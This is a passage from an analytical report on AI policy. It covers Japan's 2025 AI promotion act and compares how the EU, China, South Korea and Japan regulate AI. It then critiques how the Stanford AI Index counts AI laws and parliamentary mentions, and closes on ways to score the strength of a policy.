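Japan's AI statute of June 2025 requires much less of companies. The official English translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has one article on the responsibilities of businesses that develop, sell or use AI. Businesses are to "endeavor" to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The act does not define failure to cooperate and sets no penalties.

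The government has more specific tasks: it must write guidelines on the proper use of AI, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and use what it learns to guide and advise companies. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* reports that the government approved the guidelines on 19 December 2025 and a national AI plan four days later. Chambers adds that the government may publicly name a company that violates its obligations. The act does not mention naming companies, so this power presumably comes from a phrase allowing "other necessary measures". Publicity may still be effective in Japan, where companies often follow informal official advice, but it is a reputational sanction, like those that supporters of self-regulation rely on.

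Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* explains that Japan avoided strict rules and penalties because it wanted to raise low levels of AI investment and adoption, and such measures might discourage companies. The government's summary of the law, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, states the aim of becoming the "friendliest country" for AI. Both houses of parliament nonetheless passed a non-binding resolution urging stronger measures against deepfakes, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

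In January 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards after Grok produced the deepfakes that also led to Ofcom's investigation in Britain. The minister in charge said that X had not yet replied and that the government would consider every option, including new legislation. Japan's privacy, copyright and criminal laws still apply to AI, but the new act adds little to them.

A company selling hiring software in South Korea has specific duties, which the ministry will be able to enforce with small fines after the grace period. In Japan, the same company has guidelines and may receive advice. Although both countries have national AI statutes, the Korean act is weak ethical regulation, while the Japanese act is closer to market orientation with some official guidance.

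### Rights against the state and order on its behalf

The four governments' methods are more alike than the interests they protect. All four promote AI while setting rules for it, and all rely on companies to do at least the first check. They differ widely in how heavily they can penalize a breach.

| | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What a breach can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Legislators, with details from standards bodies and codes | Mostly the maker, then national authorities or the AI Office | Fines of up to 7% of turnover, withdrawal from the market |
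| China | Government agencies | The provider, then the internet regulator before launch | Suspension, removal, fines under other laws |
| South Korea | Parliament and the science ministry | The company, with inspections only in exceptional cases during the grace period | A corrective order and fines of up to 30 million won |
| Japan | Parliament sets principles, the government writes guidelines | Nobody has a specific duty to inspect | Advice and perhaps publicity |

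By these tests, "state-led" describes China best. It also fits the EU's aims and sanctions. In South Korea, it fits the written rules but not how they are applied in 2026, and it hardly fits how Japan treats companies.

Rules described as "ethical" differ more in whom they protect, and from whom. Several of the EU's rules restrain governments. The act bans social scoring by public bodies as well as companies, and largely bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the act, explains that a public authority will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. Korea's high-impact list also covers official decisions and criminal investigations.

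These protections are incomplete, and many of the EU rules meant to protect citizens from their own governments are among the last to take effect. The EU act does not apply to military or national security uses, and most of its duties for police and welfare agencies are among those the omnibus postponed. Some public authorities can keep using older systems until 2030 without meeting the requirements.

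Chinese rules protect people from companies, including against price discrimination and fake videos, but give them much less protection from the state. The content rules also protect the political order from its critics. A service could breach them by letting users discuss official corruption, a freedom that European law protects. A provider can appeal against a regulator's decision, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and are unlikely to overturn a decision on a political question.

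Both the EU and China require companies to put machine-readable marks on synthetic images, and a researcher comparing the texts would reasonably classify both rules as direct regulation for the sake of transparency. That comparison would miss a difference in legal recourse: a company that thinks officials are using such a rule to suppress satire can take them to an independent court in the EU but not in China.

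## What counts as an AI law

The EU's AI Act and China's rules on AI-generated content are among the strictest AI rules in force, but neither appears in the count of AI laws that Stanford publishes each year in its AI Index. The Index counts "AI-related" laws, which until the 2026 edition meant enacted national laws that contained the words "artificial intelligence". The Index's ranking of countries, described in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), uses these totals as one of its indicators, "AI Legislation Passed", so a change in the counting rules could move a country up or down.

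### How the 2025 edition counted

The researchers behind Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) applied five rules:

1. They searched for "artificial intelligence", in the local languages, in the full text of laws. They used the online databases of 116 places: 114 countries, Hong Kong and Macao.
2. They kept a law only if a national legislature had passed it and it had received a president's signature, royal assent or the equivalent.
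3. They dropped laws that the country had since repealed.
4. If a legislature had added AI to an older law, they generally dated the law to the year of the addition.
5. They added one to the country's total for each law, however many provisions on AI it contained.

This gave 204 laws in 39 countries for 2016 to 2024. The yearly number rose from one in 2016 to 40 in 2024.

For example, the researchers counted a French media law as an AI law of 2024 because an amendment that year added the words they were looking for. The amendment allowed Arcom, a regulator France formed in 2021 by merging two others, to use AI to monitor online platforms. Arcom's tasks include fighting online piracy. The law was apparently France's only entry for 2024, and Stanford HAI's description doesn't suggest that it restricts anyone's use of AI.

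The same rules can exclude laws that matter more. A law regulating "automated decisions" in hiring does not count if it never mentions "artificial intelligence", even though most of the software it covers may use AI.

Access to databases also affected the result. The 2024 edition covered 130 places, but the researchers later cut the list to 116 because they had trouble accessing some national databases. Colombia was among the countries dropped, and Peru was on neither list. In the 2024 edition, Stanford also warned that some databases allowed searches only by title. For those, the researchers used the websites' general search functions, which could easily miss a law that mentions AI deep in its text.

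### Laws that barely mention AI

For the 2024 edition, two people rated how relevant each law was to AI, and a third settled their disagreements. A high rating meant the law was fundamentally about AI, as with the American AI Training Act of 2022, which requires AI training for certain federal employees. A medium rating meant AI was a significant part of a broader law. A low rating meant the law mentioned AI only in passing. For example, a 2018 American spending act mentions AI mainly where it encourages agencies to consider training workers in fields such as cybersecurity and energy.

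| Year | High or medium relevance | Low relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2017 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2018 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| 2019 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 2020 | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| 2021 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 2022 | 21 | 18 | 39 |
| 2023 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| **Sum** | **99** | **53** | **152** |

(Stanford's text gives a total of 148, four fewer than its yearly figures add up to.)

About a third of the 152 laws mentioned AI only in passing, and no more than 14 were fundamentally about it. The total fell by 11 in 2023, but laws rated as having low relevance to AI accounted for ten of the 11. The number of more relevant laws hardly changed, so the fall probably doesn't reflect a loss of interest in AI just after ChatGPT appeared.

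The 2025 edition has no such ratings, although they were needed just as much. Its examples from 2024 include a Latvian law that requires labels on AI-generated political advertising and an Austrian law that sets up an advice centre on AI with €700,000 a year in funding. Each counts as one law, like the French media law.

An omnibus law such as the US defence authorisation act, at the other extreme, counts once even though it can contain many sections on AI that members of Congress first proposed as separate bills. If Congress had passed those bills one by one, the American total would be higher, but the legal requirements would be the same. Counting sections instead would inflate the totals of countries that divide their laws into many short sections.

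### The 2026 method

In 2026, Stanford HAI replaced its own search for national laws with data from Digital Policy Alert and limited the count to the G20. Software now does most of the counting, in four stages.

An AI agent searches a fixed set of legislative websites in the local language, using terms such as "machine learning" and "algorithm" as well as "artificial intelligence", and collects the addresses of pages that seem to contain legislation. Google's language model Gemini then classifies each text by whether it is legislation relevant to AI and by type, such as a primary law, a secondary regulation or a strategy. The software discards any text that falls below a set level of relevance.

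Third, the model reads the remaining laws again and extracts details such as the sectors they affect and whether they are in force or only proposed. It also records each law's title and number so that the software can remove duplicates. Fourth, it copies the passages that support its decisions. Stanford's team then reviewed every law on the resulting list by hand.

The new method uses more search terms than the old one, which should bring in laws that never use the words "artificial intelligence". Its relevance test should remove laws like the French one, so a country's total could rise or fall. The copied passages are an improvement because anyone with access to them can see why the model included a law.

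The person who does the final review can remove a law that does not belong on the list but will not notice one that the agent never found. Stanford HAI does not give the relevance threshold or estimate how many laws the software misses.

### The country totals side by side

The table below gives the totals for the main countries in three editions. A dash means the country is not on that edition's chart. The charts in the first two editions list only the top 15 places, so China and Japan, which are not on the 2024 chart, had at most three laws each in that edition.

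| Country | 2024 edition (2016–23) | 2025 edition (2016–24) | 2026 edition (2016–25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23 | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Portugal | 15 | 20 | – |
| Belgium | 12 | 18 | – |
| South Korea | 11 | 13 | 17 |
| Spain | 11 | 11 | – |
| Italy | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| France | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| China | – | 4 | 1 |
| Germany | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Japan | – | 4 | 10 |
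| **All places covered** | **148** | **204** | **96** |

(The last figure is the sum of the bars on the 2026 chart.)

The counts in the first two editions are mostly consistent. The 2025 edition reports four American laws for 2024, which added to the earlier 23 make 27. The counts for Portugal, South Korea and the United Kingdom also add up. Russia's ten earlier laws and seven from 2024 make 17, but its total is given as 20, so the researchers must have added three older laws.

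The 2026 edition's totals are inconsistent with those in the other two editions. They cover an extra year, so they should be at least as high as before unless a country repealed some of its laws. Yet the totals fell for five of the nine countries that appear in both the 2025 and 2026 tables. Stanford HAI warns that the numbers may differ because the method has changed, but does not explain the changes country by country.

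Some of the differences are due to G20 membership. Portugal, Belgium and Spain dropped out because they are not individual members, although Portugal had been joint second in the world.

The American total fell from 27 to 25 even though Congress passed the Take It Down Act, on intimate images and deepfakes, in 2025, so at least three older laws must have dropped out. The relevance test is the most likely reason, since the 2024 edition had already rated some American laws as low relevance. The test could also explain the smaller falls in Italy and the United Kingdom, and perhaps China's fall from four to one.

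The extra year can explain only part of the increases. The G20 passed 11 AI-related laws in 2025, according to the 2026 chart. At least one was American and at least one Italian, so France, Germany, Japan and South Korea passed at most nine. But the combined total for those four countries rose by 12. The new count must therefore include at least three older laws that the old one left out, probably because the search terms were wider. Japan's total rose the most, from four to ten. Its 2025 AI statute accounts for one of the six additional laws, but the origin of the other five is unclear.

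Russia's fall from 20 to five is the hardest change to explain. The 2025 edition counted seven Russian laws for 2024 alone, more than the 2026 edition counts for the whole decade. If the relevance test had removed a third of Russia's laws, in line with the worldwide share of low ratings in the 2024 edition, about 13 would have remained. One of the seven laws from 2024 also seems too relevant to fail the test. It governs the sharing of anonymised personal data for AI development and regulates decisions made with AI.

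The new software might also treat an amendment as a duplicate of the law it changes, which would lower Russia's count because many Russian laws amend earlier ones. The agent might have had trouble with Russian websites too. Comparing the two lists law by law would show why they differ, but until someone publishes that comparison, neither Russian figure is safe to quote alone. The 2026 edition is also inconsistent about Russia. Its text names Russia and Saudi Arabia as countries that passed "very few, if any" such laws, while its chart shows as many for Russia as for Germany.

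The counting method changed between Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025) and its *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026). The change is easy to miss because the titles differ by only one digit. Russia's count is 15 lower in the later chart, and a reader who hasn't seen the notes could mistake the drop for repealed laws.

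### Rules that no national parliament passed

The AI Act falls outside a count of national laws because the EU's institutions adopted it. For the 2024 edition, Stanford searched the EU's legal database separately and reported EU rules in their own section. This is reasonable, since adding the act to every member state's total would count one text 27 times. But it makes the national totals misleading for EU members. Italy's total includes Law 132, which counts as one law, but not the much stricter AI Act. Germany has half as many laws as Japan in the 2026 table, although companies in Germany face much heavier penalties.

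The 2026 table also omits Chinese agency measures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) lists three that China had enacted by 2023, but China's total in the table is one, which is too low to include them all. A strict count of statutes excludes these measures because the legislature did not vote on them. As a result, China, one of the world's most active regulators of AI, appears near the bottom of the table, level with Argentina, Canada and India.

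The 2025 edition did not apply this rule strictly to Belgium. One of its five examples of AI laws from 2024 is a royal decree that sets up a committee to advise the Belgian government on AI. Belgian ministers prepare royal decrees and the king signs them, with no vote in parliament, so the decree should not have counted under the rule. It also places no duty on any company. If other decrees were also counted, that would help explain why Belgium had 18 laws when China had four.

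Stanford HAI counts American agency rules separately. It searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for "artificial intelligence" and found 58 "AI-related regulations" in 2025, after 59 in 2024. There is no matching count for China, so the Index includes agency rules from the United States but not from China, the country that relies on them most.

The word "regulation" is also misleading here. The president's office issued 28 of the 58 documents from 2025, including the January order to remove barriers to AI development and the December order against state AI laws. Both count as regulations, although their purpose was to reduce regulation. In 2024, the Federal Election Commission added one by stating that an existing law against misrepresentation in campaigns applies whatever technology people use.

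A fairer table would have separate columns for statutes, agency rules and supranational law. China would score low in the first column and high in the second. Each EU country would have a note that the AI Act applies there too. The 2026 software already labels documents by type, so such a table should not be hard to produce.

### How many laws have US states passed?

State totals vary as much as national ones, even for a single year. The Index and two other publications give different figures for 2023.

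| Source | State bills proposed in 2023 | State laws enacted in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) | More than 40 | No total |
| *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) | 191 | 14 |
| AI Index, 2024 edition | 150 | 38 |
| AI Index, 2025 edition | No total | 49 |

The source with the most proposals has the fewest enacted laws, so it cannot simply have used a broader definition for both. Its compilers may have counted any bill that touched on AI as a proposal but been more selective about enacted laws. The Index counts any enacted law whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", including budget and technology acts that a specialist might ignore.

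The Index's count of state AI laws for 2023 rose from 38 in the 2024 edition to 49 in the 2025 edition. The 2025 edition also included laws from a list kept by MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, even if they never use the words "artificial intelligence". This probably explains much of the increase. The change also affected earlier years, and the total for 2016 to 2023 rose from 96 to about 134.

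The Index gives 131 state laws for 2024 and 150 for 2025, but it is not entirely clear which rule produced the second figure. A footnote in the 2026 edition limits the count to laws that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", while according to Stanford HAI's appendix, the team again added laws from MultiState's list that do not contain it. The appendix is probably right. The state totals on the maps in the two editions add up to 265 for 2016 to 2024 and 416 for 2016 to 2025. The difference is 151, close to the 150 laws reported for 2025, as it would be if the researchers had kept the same rule.

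The two totals are not independent because the Index includes laws from MultiState, which partly explains any agreement between them. Where they differ, the Index's total will tend to be higher, because its keyword search can add laws that MultiState's staff did not consider to be about AI.

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* cites a tally by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents state lawmakers and their staff. By partway through 2024, at least 40 states had introduced AI bills, and six states, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands had adopted resolutions or passed laws. This tally can't be compared directly with the Index's 131, because it covers only part of the year and counts states and territories rather than laws.

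Even a full-year count of measures by the same organisation would differ from the Index. It would include resolutions, which often express an opinion or ask for a study and usually don't bind companies. It would also include measures from territories, while the Index covers only the 50 states. But the Index may include laws on other subjects that mention AI once. The first two differences would make the organisation's total higher and the third would make it lower, so the two totals could be similar even if the lists were quite different.

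The examples in the 2025 edition show how mixed these lists are. Massachusetts passed a $1.26 billion act to modernise its computer systems, with $25 million (2%) for AI. New York required social media companies to publish their terms of service, and Colorado passed an act against discrimination by AI systems. Each of these counts as one law. Colorado, Massachusetts, Alabama and Mississippi each passed four AI-related laws in 2024, but companies did not necessarily face similar duties in all four states.

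### Comparing years and comparing countries

A count is most useful for following one group of countries over time, with laws counted under one rule. In the 2025 edition, the rise from one law in 2016 to 40 in 2024 is too large for a few doubtful entries to explain. The relevance ratings in the 2024 edition also support this rise: laws of high or medium relevance increased from one in 2016 to 20 in 2021. Their number then levelled off for two years, which is not visible in the overall totals.

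Part of the rise may still come from a change in vocabulary. As the term "artificial intelligence" became more common, officials probably began using it in laws where they once would have written "software" or "automated processing". A keyword count cannot separate this from a real increase in lawmaking. The 2026 edition's wider search terms should reduce the problem.

Combining figures from different editions can create false trends. The 2025 edition gives 40 laws for 2024 and ranks that year second to 2022, which means the researchers had raised the 2022 figure to more than 40. The 2024 edition gives only 39 for 2022, so comparing the two editions' figures would wrongly make 2024 a record year. Most of the countries had left the sample in the 2026 edition, so its figure of 11 laws for 2025 does not show a real drop of almost three-quarters from 2024.

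The same mistake exaggerates the growth in US state laws. Under the 2025 edition's rule, they rose from 49 to 131 in 2024, which is less than a tripling. They seem to have more than tripled if the previous edition's count of 38 is compared with the 2025 edition's 131.

Comparing countries is riskier than comparing years, even within one edition, because the databases differ in quality and parliaments differ in how they legislate. A parliament that passes many narrow laws will rank above one that passes a single broad law, whatever the laws require. Small differences in rank therefore mean very little, and a count of ten laws against nine is not enough to say that France is ahead of Italy. It is reasonable to say that the US Congress has passed more AI-related laws than the German parliament, because the gap is wide in every edition.

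A country can reach the top of the table mainly by passing laws that fund research and training, so a high total is not a sign of strict regulation either. For the 2024 edition, the people who rated relevance also marked whether each law of high or medium relevance was "expansive" (it builds up a country's AI capabilities) or "restrictive" (it limits how people may use AI). A law could be both or neither. They marked 13 laws from 2023 as expansive and eight as restrictive, and over the whole period expansive laws outnumbered restrictive ones by more than two to one.

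The United States has led the table in all three editions without a general federal law on AI. To rank countries by strictness, a researcher would have to read the laws and judge what they require. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) partly does this by grading countries in tiers, with separate criteria for binding duties in force and for acts that only promote AI.

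## What a count of legislative mentions measures

Parliaments often discuss AI for years before they pass a law on it, so some researchers count the discussion as well as the laws. A legislative mention is an occurrence of "artificial intelligence" in parliamentary records. Researchers can count every use of the phrase, every speech that contains it, or every session (a single meeting of a chamber or committee) where it comes up. A passing remark can add as much to a count of sessions as a day-long debate on AI, even though the debate uses the phrase far more often.

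Two invented parliaments, Northland and Southland, show how much the unit matters. Each holds one session per sitting day.

| | Northland | Southland | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting days in the year | 40 | 120 | – |
| Uses of "artificial intelligence" | 600 | 300 | Northland |
| Sessions with at least one use | 20 | 60 | Southland |
| Share of sitting days with at least one use | 50% | 50% | Neither |

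Northland's members hold a few long debates on AI, while Southland's mention it briefly and often. Southland has the higher session count only because it meets three times as often. A session count also cannot exceed the number of sessions held, so Northland could score at most 40 in a year, however much its members discussed AI.

### The count for 2024

For the 2025 edition of the AI Index, Stanford HAI searched the parliamentary records of 73 countries, Hong Kong and Macao for "artificial intelligence" in the local languages, counting at most one mention per session. The total for 2024 was 1,889, up 21% from 1,557 in 2023. Spain had the most mentions (314), followed by Ireland (145) and Australia (123), together 31% of the total. Stanford HAI found no mentions that year in 18 of the 75 places.

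Spain's figure is higher than the 262 weekdays in 2024, so it must include several meetings on the same day, most likely committee meetings as well as debates of the full chamber. A country whose online records cover only the full chamber could hardly reach such a figure.

China's National People's Congress, by contrast, meets once a year and does not publish full proceedings, so the researchers searched only the premier's yearly report on the work of the government. Under the session rule, China can therefore add at most one mention a year. Its low total results from how its legislature works and publishes, so it does not show how much Chinese officials discuss AI.

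### How 2,175 mentions became 1,557

Stanford's 2024 edition reported 2,175 mentions for 2023. The 2025 edition gave 1,557 for the same year, a drop of 28%. Its footnote says a slight adjustment to the method caused "minor differences" from earlier totals, which considerably understates the change.

The appendices of the two editions differ in two main ways, the first of which is the list of countries. The 2025 edition leaves out Angola, Bhutan, Cabo Verde, The Gambia, Israel and Samoa. (The 2024 edition gives its coverage as 80 countries in the text and 82 in the appendix, but the appendix lists 81.) Of the six omitted countries, only Israel is likely to have debated AI often. It can't have had more than 227 mentions in 2023, because Australia came third that year with 227. The shorter list therefore probably explains only a small part of the drop.

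The other difference is the unit of counting. The 2025 appendix has a rule of one mention per session, and the 2024 appendix does not. The country totals suggest that this change was the main cause.

| | 2024 edition (2016–23) | 2025 edition (2016–24) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1,490 | 710 |
| Spain | 886 | 1,200 |
| United States | 868 | At most 659 |
| Ireland | At most 868 | 659 |

(The 2025 edition does not give an American total in its text, but Ireland was third with 659, so the United States had no more than that. The same reasoning gives Ireland's limit in the 2024 edition.)

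The British total fell by more than half, even though the later edition covers an extra year. Removing other countries from the list could not have caused the drop. Spain's total rose by exactly 314, its figure for 2024, so its earlier figures did not change. The most likely explanation is that the researchers had already counted Spain by session but had counted Britain in smaller units, such as speeches or separate debates. If so, the 2024 edition ranked the two countries using different units.

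Britain could account for almost half of the 618 mentions missing from the revised worldwide count. It had 405 mentions in 2023 under the old method and at most 123 in 2024 under the new one, since it was not in the top three. This estimate assumes that its revised figure for 2023 was also about 120.

Mentions rose by 21% from 2023 to 2024 when both years are counted under a single rule. Combining the two editions' figures, 2,175 for 2023 and 1,889 for 2024, wrongly gives a fall of 13%. The long-term trend is more reliable, because both editions show growth of roughly nine or ten times since 2016. The ranking of countries is much less reliable, with Britain, Spain and the United States leading the first edition's list and Spain, Britain and Ireland leading the second's.

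### Sources of error

Some of the largest errors come from the records that researchers can search. The databases that Stanford HAI lists contain very different material. The Belgian link leads to the parliament of the Brussels region, not the national one, and the Czech link leads to the Senate, the less powerful of the country's two chambers. For Denmark, the list gives the same database of legislation that the researchers used to count Danish laws. Malta's link appears to lead to a database of parliamentary questions. In the 2024 edition, some databases allowed searches only by title, as in the count of laws.

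The session rule gives no clear way to count written questions, which do not belong to any session. In many parliaments, members can send ministers dozens of them without speaking in the chamber, and some databases store the answers alongside the debates. If each question counted separately, one member could raise a country's total considerably.

The number of sittings changes from year to year, even within one country. Parliaments usually stop meeting during an election campaign, as Britain's did in mid-2024, so mentions of AI may fall even if members are just as interested in it. Counting an unfinished period causes a similar error. Stanford also counts mentions in US congressional committee reports for each two-year Congress. Halfway through the 2023–24 Congress the count was 48, so the chart in the 2024 edition showed a decline from the previous Congress. By the end the count had reached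 136, 84% more than the previous Congress's total.

Committee reports also show that a mention may have little to do with regulation. Since 2001, the House and Senate appropriations committees, which handle federal spending, have each produced more mentions than any other committee in the same chamber. Many of these reports probably concern money for AI research or equipment.

A search for "artificial intelligence" has the same weaknesses here as in the count of laws. It misses a debate about "algorithms" that reject welfare claims, or a speech about pupils using ChatGPT for homework, if nobody uses the full phrase. It may also miss members who say only "AI", or "KI" in German. Adding search terms would find more relevant debates but also more irrelevant ones, since "algorithm" can come up in a discussion of tax software or exam results.

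Translating the search term can also distort comparisons between countries. In Polish, the endings of both words in "artificial intelligence" change with their grammatical role, so a search for the dictionary form alone would miss many uses. Members of the Swiss parliament speak German, French or Italian, and the official record keeps each speech in its original language, so a search in German alone would undercount mentions in Switzerland but not in Austria.

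Many of these errors stay roughly constant within a country, so a country's trend is more reliable than its rank, as with counts of laws. Errors from changing vocabulary are an exception. If legislators have switched from "artificial intelligence" to "AI" or the names of chatbots as the technology has become familiar, a count of the full phrase will understate recent growth in mentions.

### Witnesses at congressional hearings

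The policy chapter of the 2026 edition has no worldwide count of mentions, so the series stops at 2024. Instead, Stanford HAI reports the number of witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI, which was 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025.

Stanford HAI describes this as an almost twentyfold increase since 2017, which is accurate but depends on a very low starting point. The number fell by 22% between 2023 and 2025. A hearing with eight witnesses adds four times as much to the total as a hearing with two, so the figure reflects how committees organise their hearings as well as how often they discuss AI. It covers only one country, so it cannot replace the older count for international comparisons.

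Unlike mentions, witness data show whom legislators chose to hear. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the 2017–18 Congress to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while government's share fell from 35% to 10% and academics' from 26% to 15%. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although the "other" category, which includes charities and campaign groups, is slightly larger at 38%. As Congress has paid more attention to AI, the companies it might regulate have therefore also gained a larger role.

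In congressional hearings between 2017 and 2025, 113 witnesses testified on general AI governance and 74 on national security and defence. The House heard 36 witnesses on finance and economic policy and the Senate heard three, a difference that a single total for Congress does not show.

### Do mentions predict laws?

The 2025 edition compares each country's number of mentions with its number of AI-related laws for 2016 to 2024. Stanford HAI finds that countries with more mentions generally have more laws, but names Belgium, Portugal and Russia as exceptions that have many laws relative to their mentions.

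These exceptions matter because they are three of the four countries with the most laws in that edition. Belgium's place on the chart may be a measurement error, since its laws are national but the link for its debates leads to a regional parliament. Portugal's link leads to the journal of full-chamber debates, so committee discussions may be missing. Russia's count of laws may be wrong, since it fell from 20 to five in the next edition.

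Other countries also fit the pattern poorly. Spain had almost 500 more mentions than Britain but only one more law. Ireland ranked third in the world for mentions but had at most three laws, since it is not among the 15 countries with the most laws. The chart does not name Ireland either. If the chart leaves out countries whose legislators mention AI often but pass few laws on it, the link between mentions and laws will look stronger than it is.

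Even a strong correlation between mentions of AI and AI laws would not show that discussion leads to legislation. A bill on AI has to go through debates and committee meetings before it passes, and these add to the count of mentions. Larger or busier parliaments may also produce more of everything, including AI laws and mentions of AI.

A better test would compare each country's mentions in one year with its new laws in the next. The 2024 edition reports that worldwide mentions rose by 74% in 2023 while the number of new laws fell. The 2025 edition reports that new laws then rose from 30 in 2023 to 40 in 2024. That would fit a delay of about a year between mentions and new laws, but a single year is very weak evidence.

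The number of times legislators mention AI may be a better guide to how many AI bills they propose than to how many they pass. Members of the US Congress introduced 221 AI-related bills in 2024, up from 171 the year before, but passed only four. A single member can make a speech or introduce a bill, but passing one requires a majority.

### From counting mentions to reading speeches

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring a subject's share of all speeches. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) presents ParlaCAP, a dataset in which a language model has sorted speeches from 28 European parliaments into policy topics. Its example analysis, for 2017 to 2022, gives the percentage of speeches on each of 21 topics. A parliament that meets twice as often does not score higher on this measure. The analysis also leaves out speeches by chairpersons, who might add to a topic's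 total just by reading out the agenda.

This method is less useful for tracking AI as a subject, because its list of topics has no entry for AI. A speech on AI in hospitals would probably count under health, and one on automated hiring under employment. A researcher would first have to find the speeches on AI and could then use the topics to see which policy areas they concern.

The share of speeches that mention AI does not show whether members welcome it or fear it. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied these attitudes in speeches about AI and work. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, made between 2023 and 2026, and used multilingual searches and a language model to find the relevant ones. The model then coded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what response they wanted.

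| Response | Examples | Share of responses mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms, infrastructure | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Safeguards, limits on surveillance, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, lessons in using AI | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income | 2.3% |

More than half of the responses would speed up AI adoption, and only about a fifth would regulate or restrict it. A rise in mentions is therefore poor evidence that a parliament is preparing to regulate. A speech asking for a tax break for firms that buy hiring software counts the same as a speech asking for a ban on that software.

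The low figure for compensation does not fit earlier research on automation, which generally assumed that politicians would argue about how to help people who lose their jobs. Chueri and Törnberg found that parties instead disagree about what AI means for work and how far to restrain it. Conservative, liberal and Christian democratic parties mostly describe AI as an opportunity and want more of it. Radical-right parties agree, even though workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for them. Social democrats see AI about equally as a threat and an opportunity, but still lean towards adopting it. Greens divide evenly between regulating AI and enabling it, and the radical left most clearly supports restrictions.

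Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government are more likely to describe AI as an opportunity, while opposition parties lean towards threats and regulation, after allowing for party family, country and year. This makes it harder to forecast laws from speeches, because the members who most want new rules often lack the votes to pass them. Some may become less keen on restrictions once their party takes office.

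Speeches on AI and work still made up less than 1% of all speeches in 2026, so small changes in how the model codes them could affect the results for a single country. The findings also cover only the debate about AI and work. Parties that agree on that may disagree about deepfakes, police use of face recognition or the safety of the most advanced models.

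## Measuring the strength and delivery of policy

Policy strength is how binding a measure is, how much it covers, how much funding it provides and what enforcement it includes. Delivery is whether the government then carries out the measure. Neither can be inferred from the number of documents. A government that replaces ten guidelines with one enforceable law has fewer documents but a stronger policy, and it may still fail to deliver that policy if it hires no inspectors to enforce the law.

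A strong policy may fail even if a government delivers it in full. The EU's carbon trading scheme began in 2005 and covers about 12,000 installations. In a dissertation on climate policy, Schaffrin (2013) calls it one of the world's most ambitious climate measures, but adds that researchers still disagreed about whether it would reduce emissions.

### Strength scores in climate research

Climate researchers faced the problem of counting policies before AI researchers did. Schaffrin criticises earlier studies for treating a few new instruments, such as energy taxes, as proof that a country's overall policy had changed. A single new tax may be an exception while the rest of the policy stays the same, and two countries can both tax energy but at very different rates.

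In *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output*, Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert (2015) measure a country's policy by its density (the number of instruments) and its intensity (what the instruments contain). They assess intensity by six features, which the table below adapts to a law on hiring software.

| Feature | What a coder might ask about the law |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Does it set a definite target, and how ambitious is it? |
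| Scope | How many employers and kinds of software does it cover? |
| Integration | Does it fit with other measures, such as equality law? |
| Budget | How much money comes with it? |
| Implementation | Who has to carry it out, and what can they do if a firm refuses? |
| Monitoring | Does anyone check the results and report on them? |

Under this scheme, Djeffal and colleagues' count of instruments in AI strategies measures only density. Ye's *Assessing climate ambition through policy outputs* similarly distinguishes the depth of climate policy from its breadth, and applies the distinction to 35 major emitters from 1990 to 2020.

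The main drawback of scoring laws rather than counting them is that coders need more than a list. They have to find each law's budget, penalties and reporting duties. That is difficult to do for many countries over many years, which is probably why most AI databases record simpler measures.

### One strong law against ten weak ones

Suppose Eastland has one AI law, which bans biased hiring software, funds inspectors and requires them to publish their findings. Westland has ten guidelines from ten ministries. Each states that AI should be fair and names the sector it applies to, but provides no funding, enforcement or reporting. A coder scores every measure from 0 to 1 on the six features.

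| Feature | Eastland's law | Each Westland guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Scope | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Integration | 0.6 | 0 |
| Budget | 0.7 | 0 |
| Implementation | 1.0 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.80** | **0.07** |

Westland's ten guidelines add up to 0.67, which is less than the score of Eastland's one law. This order depends on how the features are weighted. An average gives each of the six features equal weight, but a researcher might reasonably think that a clear objective matters more than a budget.

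| Weight on objectives | Weight on each other feature | Eastland | Westland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 15% | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Raising the weight on objectives from a sixth to a quarter is enough to put Westland ahead, although neither country has changed its policy. Equal weights are no more neutral than other weights, since choosing them means judging that a budget and an inspectorate matter equally.

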